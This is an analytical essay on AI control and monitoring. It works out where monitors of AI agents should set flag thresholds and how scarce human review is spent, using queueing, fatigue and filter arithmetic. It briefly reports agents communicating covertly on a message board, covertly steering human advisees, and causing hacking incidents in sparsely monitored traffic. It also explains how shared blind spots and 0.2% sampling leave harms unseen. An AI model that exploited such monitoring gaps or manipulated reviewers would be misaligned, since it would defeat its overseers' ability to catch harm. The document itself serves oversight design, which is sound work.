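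Perkins Coie's *The Loneliness of Making the Materiality Decision* (2021) quotes another formulation from a later case, which requires that the fact would have "significantly altered the total mix of information made available". A fact can therefore be immaterial because shareholders already know enough to infer it. The test resembles asking how much a flag would change a reviewer's beliefs, given everything else the reviewer has seen.

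The Court and Takáts agree that fear of punishment can make people disclose too much. Takáts would reduce the fine for every unreported case, while the Court removed liability only for omitting minor facts. The Court's approach preserves a strong incentive to disclose important facts, but only if companies can predict which facts a judge will later consider important.

To be safe, companies that can't predict this will still disclose too much. Takáts cites a study in which the average Fortune 500 annual report grew from 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000. The standard clearly didn't keep disclosures short, though the growth doesn't prove that it failed, because businesses became more complex and new rules required more disclosure.

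### Duties to report AI incidents

Neither Takáts nor the Court considered AI, so their reasoning applies to it only by analogy. A law that punished AI developers for every unreported incident, but never for a useless report, would give them the same incentive to over-report as the banks. AI monitors would also make it cheap for developers to send regulators thousands of minor alerts.

In Takáts's model, the authority can't reconstruct what the bank knew when it decided not to report. A regulator of AI could do this if developers kept the alert, the agent's transcript and a record of how staff responded. It could then punish developers only when their decision not to report was unreasonable given that evidence. This would reduce the pressure to report everything, provided that the regulator didn't judge with hindsight.

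A materiality standard would still depend on staff recognising which incidents matter. The on-call staff at OpenAI saw no need to stop the test run after the agents' message board was discovered, so they probably would not have thought it important enough to report either. A duty to report anything that "might" matter would have covered the message board, but also many harmless oddities. The Court's test suits facts whose importance an informed person can recognise at the time. That is less safe to assume about a new kind of AI behaviour than about a company's finances.

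## Where should the threshold for a flag be set?

The earlier break-even chance of 1 in 18,000, for a sender who also takes the reader's time into account, assumes that the reader recognises every real case. Reviewers miss many of them, so the threshold has to allow for missed cases.

### The break-even probability

Let P be the probability that a case is harmful, given all the evidence so far. Let r be the chance that a reviewer who examines a harmful case catches it, L the loss that catching it averts, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is P × L. A review costs c and removes a share r of that loss, so the expected total becomes c + P × (1 − r) × L. The review is worthwhile if this total is smaller than P × L, which simplifies to

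P × r × L > c

The cut-off for P is therefore c / (r × L). Suppose L is 1,000 times c. If reviewers catch 90% of the harmful cases they examine, they should review any case with more than a 0.11% chance of being harmful. If they catch only 20%, the cut-off rises to 0.5%. Less reliable reviewers should get fewer flags, because each of their reviews costs the same but prevents less harm.

L includes only the loss that a review can still prevent. A reviewer who reads about a deleted database an hour later may be able to stop the agent from doing it again, but can't stop the first deletion. Reviews after the fact therefore have a smaller L and a higher cut-off than reviews that pause the action.

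Reviewers also stop some harmless actions. If they stop 5% of the harmless actions they review, and each mistake costs as much as ten reviews, reviewing a harmless action costs 1.5c on average. With r at 90%, this raises the cut-off from 0.11% to 0.17%.

A developer needs to know the likelihood ratio of each score to turn the cut-off into a threshold. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, a score with a likelihood ratio of about 11 raises the probability of harm to 0.11%, and a score with a ratio of about 50 raises it to 0.5%.

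The test applies to the flag with the lowest score, not to the average flag. Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 flags and nine are real, all of them among the 500 with the highest scores. Reviewers would gain nothing by reading the other 500, even though the monitor's overall precision of 0.9% is eight times the 0.11% cut-off.

### When reviewers' time is fixed

A team has limited hours on any given day, but the rule assumes that a company can always buy another review at price c. If the team can read 200 cases and 500 pass the test, adding one case means dropping another. The real value of c is then what the team loses by dropping that case, which is the case's own P × r × L.

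Suppose r is 90% and the least valuable of the 200 cases has a 0.5% chance of harm and an L of 1,000c. Reviewing it is worth 4.5c. Another case with the same L and a 0.3% chance of harm is worth 2.7c, so it passes the original test but shouldn't replace the first. A case with a 0.1% chance of harm and an L of 10,000c is worth 9c, so it should replace the first. The cut-off therefore rises on busy days and falls on quiet ones. If it stays at 4.5c for months, the company should hire more reviewers, since each additional review costs c and averts more than four times as much harm.

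Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built a system that makes such choices for fraud alerts. They used a million synthetic bank account applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent, and a model that flagged suspicious ones. For each flagged application, the system estimates how likely each of nine analysts and an automatic classifier is to judge it correctly, then assigns the flags to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's quota. The quotas apply to short periods such as a day, because an analyst with too many cases today can't use spare time from last week.

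In one version of the test, wrongly rejecting an honest customer cost 5.7% as much as accepting a fraudulent one. At that ratio, rejecting an application is cheaper than accepting it if its chance of fraud is above about 5.4%. Across all the tests, the system reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%.

The analysts were simulated, and their accuracy did not depend on how many cases they had already seen. Alves and colleagues also gave the analysts and the classifier roughly equal shares of the flags, although the classifier could have handled far more. The 8.4% therefore measures the benefit of matching cases to the right analyst and doesn't show how many cases people should review.

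### When more flags make reviewers less accurate

So far r has been constant. If reviewers become less accurate as flags multiply, the best flag rate can be well below the maximum. In this invented example, a company can choose among three thresholds:

| Flags per day | Share of all harms that are flagged | Share of flagged harms that reviewers catch | Share of all harms caught |
|---|---|---|---|
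| 100 | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| 300 | 80% | 81% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 20% | 19% |

Going from 100 to 300 flags increases the number of flagged harms by a third and lowers the reviewers' catch rate by a tenth, so they catch more harms overall. Going from 300 to 1,000 increases flagged harms by only 19% and lowers the catch rate by three-quarters, so they catch fewer. In general, a company catches the most harm when one more flag would raise the number of flagged harms by the same percentage as it lowers the catch rate.

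A company that ignored this effect could add flags and end up catching fewer harms. Suppose there are ten harms a day and L is 1,000c. The 700 additional flags contain 1.5 harms, so each has a 0.21% chance of being real. If the company assumes that the 81% catch rate it measured with 300 flags still holds, each additional review seems to pass the test, because it is worth about 1.7c. The company would expect to catch another 1.2 harms a day. But reviewers would now miss most of the harms they used to catch, so the total caught would fall from about 6.5 a day to 1.9.

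The rule therefore needs another term when r depends on the number of flags. A flag has to be worth more than c plus the harm that reviewers will miss elsewhere because they were reading that flag.

### Turan's simulation

Emre Turan, an independent researcher, applied this reasoning to coding agents in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. He collected 125 actions, many deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Some looked alarming but were harmless, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages, and others were disguised destructive commands. Simple rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and a simulated reviewer saw every action above a threshold.

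The reviewer is perfect for the first C reviews. After that, each further review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. With ℓ for the number of reviews so far, the formula is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A dangerous action gets through if its score is too low to trigger a flag or if the reviewer misses it. Turan tried every threshold for three values of C and counted any action he had not labelled safe as dangerous.

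| Reviews before accuracy falls (C) | Best flag rate | Danger let through at the best rate | Danger let through if every action is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, flagging everything was worse than flagging about two-thirds of actions. Turan states that this follows from the assumed curve and is not a finding about real people. The formula alone almost determines the last column. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the list, a reviewer who saw all 125 actions would miss roughly 61%, 52% and 36% of the dangerous ones, whatever the actions were.

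The best flag rates of 64% to 72% shouldn't guide anyone's settings, because two-thirds of the actions in the set were dangerous. In ordinary use, where perhaps one action in a thousand is dangerous, nearly all low-scoring actions would be safe. Leaving them unflagged would do very little harm, so the best flag rate would probably be far lower.

The result also depends on the order of the reviews. In the simulation, flags on harmless actions lower the catch rate because they tire the reviewer before a dangerous action arrives. If the reviewer could read the riskiest actions first, the extra flags would come last and couldn't affect the earlier reviews. A reviewer can do this with a day's worth of finished transcripts, but not with an agent that stops and waits for each approval.

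Turan also calculated the best threshold for a reviewer who never tires, treating letting through an action that should be blocked as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The best policy was to flag almost everything, as the basic rule implies. At that ratio, even a 2% chance that an action deserves blocking justifies a flag, and a quarter of the actions in the set did deserve it. The two calculations use the same actions and scores but lead to different policies, so the assumption about fatigue matters a great deal.

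The curve probably overestimates how accurate fresh reviewers are and may underestimate how accurate tired ones are. Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so they had much less accuracy to lose.

P also depends on what counts as dangerous, and people may disagree about that. Turan had an AI model label the actions in the role of three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Much of this disagreement was built into the roles, so 0.52 is a poor estimate of how closely real reviewers would agree. But a company still has to decide whose idea of risk its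 monitor should follow before it can choose a threshold.

### Research on experts who tire

Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from research on "learning to defer", in which an AI system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a human expert. Most such systems treat the expert's accuracy as constant. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its system, FALCON, decides who should handle each case based on the case itself and the number of cases it has already given the expert.

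The simulated expert first warms up and then tires. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% and then falls along an S-shaped curve towards 70%. Cases that the AI handles don't tire the expert. The designers set an upper and a lower limit on the expert's share of the work, and training penalises the system for going outside them. FALCON therefore allocates a given amount of human review, but doesn't work out how much review is worthwhile.

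Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, including everyday objects and slides of colon tissue. It was more accurate than four earlier methods on every set. Its advantage was greatest when the expert tired quickly and the expert's accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases. In that case, FALCON was about 72% accurate, averaged over all ways of dividing the work, and the best earlier method was about 67% accurate.

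Dividing the work between the AI and the expert was more accurate than leaving all of it to either one when the expert tired, but not when the expert stayed above 80% throughout. The benefit of holding cases back from a human therefore depends on how fast people tire.

The researchers had one set of real data on this, from an older study of mammogram readers in which the share of cancers correctly recalled fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON still did best when the simulated expert followed that curve. But this decline is much gentler than Turan's, where accuracy falls from 100% to 20% in 40 reviews. If a reviewer's overall catch rate fell from 78% to 66%, a lower threshold would still lead to more harms being caught as long as it increased the number of flagged harms by more than 18%. With fatigue this mild, the best flag rate could be quite high.

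These experiments also measure success differently from oversight. FALCON maximises the share of correct answers, so it counts all mistakes equally. The simulated expert errs at random, regardless of how difficult the case is. Real harms may also be so rare that even rested reviewers miss them.

### Alarm limits in the process industries

Oil refineries, chemical plants and power stations take a simpler approach and cap the number of alarms each operator receives. Major accidents drew attention to the problem of excessive alarms. Staff at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced a barrage of alarms in the five hours before an explosion and fires there on 24 July 1994, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page by Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Four years later, explosions at a gas plant in Australia killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two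 weeks. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) reports that operators there routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day and reached 8,500 during one incident.

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) published limits in 1999 in a guide known as EEMUA 191, which has since reached a fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024). The American standard ISA-18.2 adopted similar values. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines the limits from earlier editions of the guide and the standard:

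| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

A flood starts when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. The target of one alarm per ten minutes is based on the time an operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. The guidance also recommends that about 80% of alarms have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, so that high-priority alarms stand out.

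In the past, few plants met these limits. One alarm per ten minutes is 144 a day, while the Energy Institute gives averages of 1,200 a day in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. A later survey of 37 consoles found an average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation, or about 330 a day.

Engineers trying to reduce the number of alarms usually begin with the few that sound most often. At one petrochemical plant, nine alarms accounted for 85% of all alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, but the average rate fell only from about ten to about seven per ten minutes. Engineers may then have to review every alarm in the plant. HSE advises that each alarm should be useful to the operator, have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. An alarm that requires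 no action doesn't meet these criteria, even if it is always accurate.

Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes experiments at Louisiana State University that tested whether the limits are right. Students using a pipeline simulator responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, but more slowly at 20. Professional operators then worked for an hour at rates from 15 to 30. They took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where a queue began to form. At 26 seconds each, 30 alarms take 13 minutes, so the operators could not have kept up with 30 every ten minutes. They coped by spending less time on low-priority alarms.

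The two specialists conclude that the limits are conservative. But they add that an alarm rate means little unless you know what else the operator has to do, and the professionals in this test had no other work. The reported results also cover only speed, not whether the operators chose the right response. If the security analysts in Illinois had read every alert, they would have faced one every 19 seconds, slightly above the rate at which these operators fell behind.

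Removing alarms has drawbacks too. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, a review of the published evidence by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, found that efforts to reduce alarms had been less successful than expected, apparently because they deprived operators of information. One answer is to keep recording the events without interrupting anyone. An operator, or a reviewer of AI agents, could then look them up while investigating a more serious flag.

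Companies that monitor AI agents could copy this method, but they would need their own numbers. A reviewer who takes five minutes to read a flagged transcript can handle at most 12 an hour, and fewer if the work is tiring or the reviewer has other tasks. A cap also doesn't determine which flags to keep, so a company still has to compare P × r × L across cases. If the cap excludes many cases worth reviewing, the company needs more reviewers or another form of protection.

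### Irreversible harm

When a harm is enormous and irreversible, such as an agent destroying a company's only backups, a false alarm seems trivial by comparison, and there is a case for flagging everything. If L is a million times c and reviewers catch 90% of harmful cases, the cut-off is about a 1 in 900,000 chance of harm, and few monitors can be confident that an action's risk is below that.

This reasoning is sound as long as r stays at 90%. If r falls as flags multiply, a larger L doesn't justify more flags for the same reviewers. Once the cost of reviewing is negligible, only the share of harms caught matters, and in the invented example that share is highest at 300 flags a day whether a harm costs $1 million or $1 billion. A larger L does justify hiring more reviewers. Ten teams that each read 100 of the 1,000 flags would catch 90% of the flagged harms, or 85.5% of all harms.

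Even that may not be enough. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, British guidance for hazardous industrial sites, lets a company claim that an ordinary safety alarm needing a human response reduces risk by a factor of at most ten. To claim more, the company must treat the sensor, the alarm and the operator's response together as a safety system and meet a stricter standard. Under the ordinary limit, the arrangement fails at least one time in ten, which is a poor defence against a catastrophe however many alarms it raises.

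Plants therefore have devices that act without an operator. In *OperAItor* (2026), which tests AI agents as operators of a simulated chemical plant, a worsening fault first sets off an alarm, then an interlock (an automatic protective device), and finally a plant shutdown. Acknowledging the alarm doesn't clear the interlock, so the protection remains even if an operator dismisses the alarm by reflex.

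Software can block an AI agent's actions in the same way. Suppose again that L is 1,000c, and that wrongly blocking a harmless action costs 10c. Assume for simplicity that reviewers never stop harmless actions. Allowing an action then has an expected cost of P × L, reviewing it costs c + P × (1 − r) × L, and blocking it costs (1 − P) × 10c. The cheapest choice depends on the probability of harm:

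| Harmful cases that reviewers catch | Allow | Review | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Below 0.11% | 0.11% to 8.2% | Above 8.2% |
| 20% | Below 0.5% | 0.5% to 1.1% | Above 1.1% |

When reviewers are less reliable, the range of cases sent to them should narrow at both ends. With these costs, reviewing is never the cheapest choice if reviewers catch less than about 10%. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught less than that after 50 requests.

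Automatic blocking depends on the monitor's accuracy. It can't stop a harmful action that gets a low score. When users' requests were vague, Claude Code's classifier blocked permitted actions about as often as forbidden ones. A block can also do harm, for example by interrupting an agent halfway through moving a database.

A delay is often cheaper, because it can make an irreversible action reversible. Suppose a company keeps all files deleted by agents for 30 days, and restoring them costs 20c, while losing them would cost 1,000c. With reviewers who catch 90% of harmful deletions, the cut-off for review rises from 0.11% to 5.6%, so far fewer deletions need a flag. However, the company has to notice the loss within 30 days, and a delay doesn't help once an agent has published a secret.

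## How should reviewers' limited attention be spent?

If a company keeps deleted files for 30 days and the flag about a deletion waits 31 days for a reviewer, the company can no longer recover the files. Flags wait longer as reviewers get closer to full capacity, and the wait grows much faster than the workload.

### How long a case waits

Suppose one reviewer can clear μ cases an hour and λ cases arrive in an average hour. The average time from a case's arrival to the reviewer's decision is

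1 / (μ − λ) hours

If a reviewer can clear 10 cases an hour and 8 arrive, each case takes 30 minutes on average from arrival to completion, including 6 minutes of review. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, the average rises to 2 hours, and at 10 or more, the queue grows without limit. At 9.5 an hour the reviewer is still idle 5% of the time, but can't save those idle minutes for the next rush.

The formula assumes that a single reviewer takes cases in order, that they arrive independently at random, and that most reviews are short but a few are long. If every review took exactly 6 minutes, the average at 8 cases an hour would be 18 minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the wait before a review starts:

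average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of capacity in use, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. In the first example, ρ is 0.8 and c is 1, so the wait is 24 minutes. Suppose AI summaries cut the average review to 5 minutes, but a few misleading ones cause long investigations that raise c² to 5. The wait rises to 30 minutes despite the shorter average review.

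Delays are worse when alerts come in bursts, which can happen when one faulty agent sets off many related alerts at once. If the same 8 cases an hour came in bursts of ten, the average time to a decision would be 2 hours and 45 minutes instead of 30 minutes. Most alerts in a burst have to wait while the reviewer handles others, and the reviewer has nothing to do in the quiet periods between bursts.

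Spare capacity therefore reduces delays more than one might expect. At 9.5 cases an hour, a second reviewer sharing the queue would cut the average delay from 2 hours to under 8 minutes. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, compares the expected wait with the time in which someone can still undo an action. If the wait is longer, human review comes too late. When cases arrive faster than reviewers can clear them, *SARC* recommends hiring reviewers, escalating fewer cases, or blocking actions by default.

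A long queue can also make reviews worse. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer minimising total costs responds to congestion by leaving more low-risk cases unchecked and spending less time on the rest. This is only a prediction, but Ndichu and colleagues report that overloaded security analysts skim alerts by severity and rely too heavily on their tools' scores.

One protection is to cap reviewers' hours, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes for institutions that review AI output. A limit of, say, 100 hours a week keeps reviewers from rushing, but the excess work goes into a backlog. If 110 hours of work arrive each week, the backlog reaches 520 hours after a year.

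A serious incident could fill the queue far faster. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers read about 50 transcripts a week. At that rate, an incident that produced 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks to clear. Reviewers would presumably work faster in an emergency, but not fast enough to clear those flags in a week with the same care.

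### Merging related alerts

If a reviewer could treat each burst of ten alerts as one case that took 12 minutes, the average time to a decision would fall from 2 hours 45 minutes to about 14 minutes. Merging suits alerts that share a cause. At the Illinois security centre, for example, three recurring causes accounted for most of the harmless alerts that were explained.

AI can also group events that aren't identical. Anthropic describes a method in which a model summarises each interaction, then combines hundreds of summaries, usually from one user, into a report on overall behaviour. The report can reveal patterns that no single interaction shows, and it cites representative interactions so that a person can check the model's conclusions.

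Merging alerts fails when one alert in a group differs from the rest. Suppose an agent sets off 200 alerts while replacing old passwords, and in one case it also sends a password outside the company. A reviewer who opens five of the 200 at random has a 2.5% chance of seeing that case. Grouping alerts by destination as well as cause would separate it, but only if the designer thought of destinations beforehand.

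The number of alerts is also evidence. The Illinois intruder stood out because one machine produced 1,100 alerts in four hours, so a merged alert should show a running count and notify the reviewer again if the count jumps.

Field evidence on automatic grouping is scarce. Ndichu and colleagues cover 30 studies of systems that link security alerts or reconstruct whole attacks from them. Researchers tested most of the representative systems on public benchmarks or in simulations, where attacks and background activity may be tidier than at a real company.

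### Severity levels and ranking

Severity levels let reviewers take urgent cases out of order, which speeds up decisions on those cases but delays the others. The table shows the average time to a decision for one reviewer who can clear 10 cases an hour and receives 9.5. The reviewer takes urgent cases first but finishes any review already under way.

| Share of cases graded urgent | Urgent cases | Other cases |
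|---|---|---|
| No grading | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 12 minutes | 2 hours 12 minutes |
| 50% | 17 minutes | 3 hours 43 minutes |
| 90% | 45 minutes | 13 hours 12 minutes |

The overall average wait is 2 hours in every row, because grading only changes the order. With 10% of cases graded urgent, those cases wait 1 hour and 48 minutes less and the rest wait 12 minutes more. With 90% graded urgent, the grade is much less useful, and a real case that the monitor wrongly graded as minor waits more than half a day. Claude had this problem when it graded the severity of software flaws, rating more than 90% of them critical or high.

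Each level also needs a promised response, because without one it only describes the case. Reviewers must have the capacity to keep these promises. For example, a company might promise to decide urgent cases within 30 minutes and pause the agent until then, decide ordinary cases by the end of the day, and check only a sample of minor ones.

A promised response time for urgent flags should cover the decision, not just the start of the review. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later, which would have met a promise to open every urgent flag within five minutes, but OpenAI took another 2.5 hours to stop the run.

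*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that each escalation specify who decides, what evidence supports the flag, what the agent may not do in the meantime, and what must happen before it can resume. It also warns that stopping everything for one ambiguous case can delay unrelated, low-risk work.

Ranking goes further than severity levels by giving each case its own place in the queue. It keeps information that a yes-or-no flag discards. The reviewer can start at the top and stop when time runs out, so nobody has to choose a fixed threshold in advance.

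The best field evidence comes from medicine. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied 11,252 chest scans of patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung. After the hospital introduced software that moved suspicious scans to the front of the queue, the average time to a first report for patients who had a clot fell from 69 to 47 minutes during working hours. Outside those hours it fell from 45 to 42 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance.

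Queue arithmetic predicts this, since scans arrived more often during working hours. In the example above, putting a tenth of cases first shortens their wait by 108 minutes at 9.5 arrivals an hour but by only 19 minutes at 8. An earlier theoretical paper, *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023), likewise found that ranking helps most in busy, short-staffed departments.

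The hospital study compared two periods, so other changes could have contributed to the improvement. The researchers also excluded nearly a third of the scans because their recorded times were impossible. But the savings were close to a queueing model's predictions, which makes an unrelated cause less likely.

Reviewers of AI agents may never reach the bottom of a ranked list, in which case a low rank has the same effect as no flag. Radiologists in this hospital eventually read every scan, so a low rank only delays the report. If AI cases arrive faster than reviewers can clear them, reviewers may read the high-ranked cases promptly and never get to the low-ranked ones, so managers need to know the age of the oldest unread case as well as the average wait.

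### Getting more from each review

Asking a user to approve a whole plan replaces dozens of requests with one, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands. But the approval is only useful while the agent follows the plan. Software can ask for approval again when an action departs from the plan, if it can detect the departure.

Showing the evidence behind a flag can save time too. If a flag shows only "risk score: 87", the reviewer has to search the transcript or trust the monitor. Suppose links to the relevant steps cut the average review from 6 minutes to 5. The reviewer could then clear 12 cases an hour, and with 9.5 arriving each hour, the average time to a decision would fall from 2 hours to 24 minutes.

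Reviewers have to be able to check the evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people examined an AI's answers more closely when checking took less effort or the stakes were higher. It also cites a review by Fok and Weld that found explanations improve people's decisions only if they make an answer easier to verify. A list of the files a command would delete would probably help a reviewer, but a fluent paragraph about why the command is dangerous may not.

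The choice of what evidence to show a reviewer can also steer their decision. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents had covert instructions to favour one option, and the people they advised chose that option 86% of the time. Some would probably have chosen it anyway, so the figure overstates the agents' influence. Still, a reviewer who reads only an AI's summary can't notice what it leaves out, so reviewers should be able to open the full transcript.

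Another approach is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. In an experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that measures of this kind, which force people to stop and think, reduced overreliance on AI, whereas explanations did not. Participants disliked the most effective measures most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. These measures also take time, so a company with a long queue should keep them for decisions with serious consequences.

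Rotating reviewers might limit fatigue. In the mammogram study described earlier, the share of cancers that readers correctly recalled fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. If the decline was steady, one person reading all 100 would average 72%, and two fresh readers with 50 each would average 75%. The gain would be larger for work that tires people faster.

This case for rotation is indirect, and rotation has drawbacks. A new reviewer may not know that a colleague saw a similar alert yesterday, and OpenAI's investigators had already failed to connect warnings that different people had seen. Rotation also can't help when nearly all flags are false, because the next reviewer will soon learn to discount them too. Rotating people between flagged cases and ordinary work may be more useful. Bainbridge observed in 1983 that automation can deprive operators of the routine practice they need to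 handle rare failures, and a reviewer who sees only alarming transcripts may similarly forget what normal ones look like.

### Filtering by a second model

A second model can examine each flag and discard those it classifies as false. Suppose Monitor A checks a million runs at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, and each review takes five minutes. Suppose also that the second model removes 95% of the false flags and 5% of the real ones.

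| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Real flags | 90 | 85.5 |
| False flags | 9,999 | 500 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Review time | 841 hours | 49 hours |

If reviewers have 200 hours and recognise every real case they read, they find about 21 of the 100 harmful runs without the filter and about 85 with it. The filter discards a few real flags, but without it reviewers would not have reached most of those flags anyway. A precision of 14.6% should also weaken the low-prevalence effect.

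These rates are realistic for at least one product. In Anthropic's March tests, the second stage of Claude Code's auto mode removed about 95% of the first stage's false flags on ordinary actions. It also discarded about 11% of the first stage's correct flags, more than twice the share in the example, though the tests included few dangerous actions.

The filter's accuracy must be measured on flagged runs, not ordinary ones. The only harmless runs it receives are those the first monitor wrongly flagged, and similar models may make similar mistakes. If the filter removed only 70% of those false flags, about 3,000 would remain, and the review would take more than 250 hours.

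A filter that only discards flags can't catch harmful runs that the first monitor missed. In the example, the two models together miss 14.5% of harmful runs, compared with 10% for Monitor A alone. To lower the miss rate, the second model has to read runs that the first did not flag and raise its own flags.

Shared blind spots matter most when two models both read every run and either can raise a flag. Suppose that, of 100 harmful runs, the first model misses 10 and the second misses 5. If their misses were independent, an average of only 0.5 runs would get past both. But suppose four of the 100 are of a type that neither model ever recognises. The first model then misses six of the other 96, and the second misses one. Even if those remaining misses are independent, about 4.1 runs get past both on average, eight times as many as if all the misses were independent.

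Adding a third model with the same blind spot would hardly help, since almost all the remaining misses are of a type that none of the models can detect. Models from different developers, or a simple rule that checks for a specific forbidden action, would be more likely to catch what the current models miss. Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may share blind spots even with the agents they monitor.

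A second model can also be less accurate than the first. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an AI agent investigated 60 possible fraud cases after a simpler classifier had scored them. The agent judged 39 correctly, while a cut-off on the classifier's score judged 43 correctly. The difference could be due to chance, but the extra investigation did not produce a large improvement.

The researchers then tried a rule that sent a case to a person when the agent disagreed with a confident classifier. It selected two cases, and the agent was wrong about both, so disagreement was a good reason to escalate a case. But the rule missed the agent's other 19 errors, so agreement did little to show that the agent was right. The researchers also chose the rule after seeing these cases, so it might do worse on new ones.

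Security operations centres have the longest experience with such filters, but Ndichu and colleagues found persistent gaps in the evidence on whether AI screening works in new environments and against attackers who adapt. They recommend measuring how much a filter shortens the queue at a fixed miss rate. They also recommend training the filter on older alerts and testing it on newer ones to measure how quickly its accuracy declines.

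### Selective review against blanket review

Suppose a team has 10 hours to oversee 1,000 runs. If it reviews every run, each gets 36 seconds. If a monitor selects 50 for review, each gets 12 minutes. Selective review finds more harm overall if the extra time uncovers more additional harm in those 50 runs than 36-second reviews would have found in the other 950.

The most direct evidence for selective review is a 2025 experiment by Kale and colleagues, described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. At a false positive rate of 1%, having software choose which cases people reviewed raised the true positive rate by about 15% over having people review every case.

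The experiment measured the gain at a single false positive rate, in a test of covert misbehaviour by AI agents rather than in a company's ordinary work. The gain could shrink or disappear at another rate, or where misbehaviour is much rarer.

Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant found no such benefit, but reviewing all 18 actions was easy. Selection should help more when full review is impossible, as it usually is for a company with thousands of agents.

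Filtering flags may also change how accurate reviewers are. *READY or Not* (2026), which is about deploying AI agents in companies, points out that a more selective policy may send people harder cases. A reviewer who is right about 83% of all flags might be right about a smaller share of those left after a filter removes the easy ones. A company that changes its filter should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy again.

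### Who checks the filter?

A critic could object that automatic triage only moves the problem of trust from the agent to the filter. This is close to what happens at Anthropic. According to Pistillo and colleagues, its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 reach a person after automated filtering and AI summaries. Software screens out the rest, about 99.95% of the flags. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review steps.

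The objection is right that the filter needs evidence of its own, but a filter is easier to test than an agent. A filter has one narrow task, and developers can run the same version on thousands of cases with known answers. An agent can do almost anything its tools allow, so no list of test cases covers its behaviour. A filter also needs no power except to pass on a case or discard it.

Testing the filter doesn't help with transcripts that no monitor reads. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's monitors read all of some kinds of internal traffic but only 0.2% of others. It adds that the hacking incidents behind Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, if the sampling were independent, monitors would have about an 18% chance of reading at least one transcript from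 an incident that left 100.

Reviewing some randomly chosen cases is a partial answer, because random selection doesn't depend on the filter. A team that reads 50 cases a week could choose five at random. It should draw some from the flags that the filter discarded and some from runs that were never flagged.

In the worked example, about 1 in 2,100 discarded flags is real, while about 1 in 99,000 unflagged runs has a real problem. Discarded flags are therefore a much better place to look for the filter's mistakes, but reviewers can find what the first monitor missed only by checking unflagged runs.

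At five random checks a week, reviewers would take about eight years, on average, to find one of those wrongly discarded flags. If an update broke the filter so badly that one discarded flag in ten was real, they would need only about two weeks on average. Random checks can therefore protect a company against a filter that has stopped working, but proving that a filter rarely misses anything takes far larger samples.

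## How can one tell that a flag has stopped carrying information?

Most companies judge a flag by numbers their software already records, such as how often the flag appears and how often reviewers dismiss it. These numbers can look good for a useless flag and bad for one that works well.

### Numbers that mislead

A high dismissal rate, like doctors' high override rates, may reflect good judgement or no judgement. If 5% of flags are real, a perfect reviewer dismisses 95% of all flags, the same share as a reviewer who dismisses 95% at random. But in 400 flags, the perfect reviewer finds all 20 real cases, while the other finds one on average.

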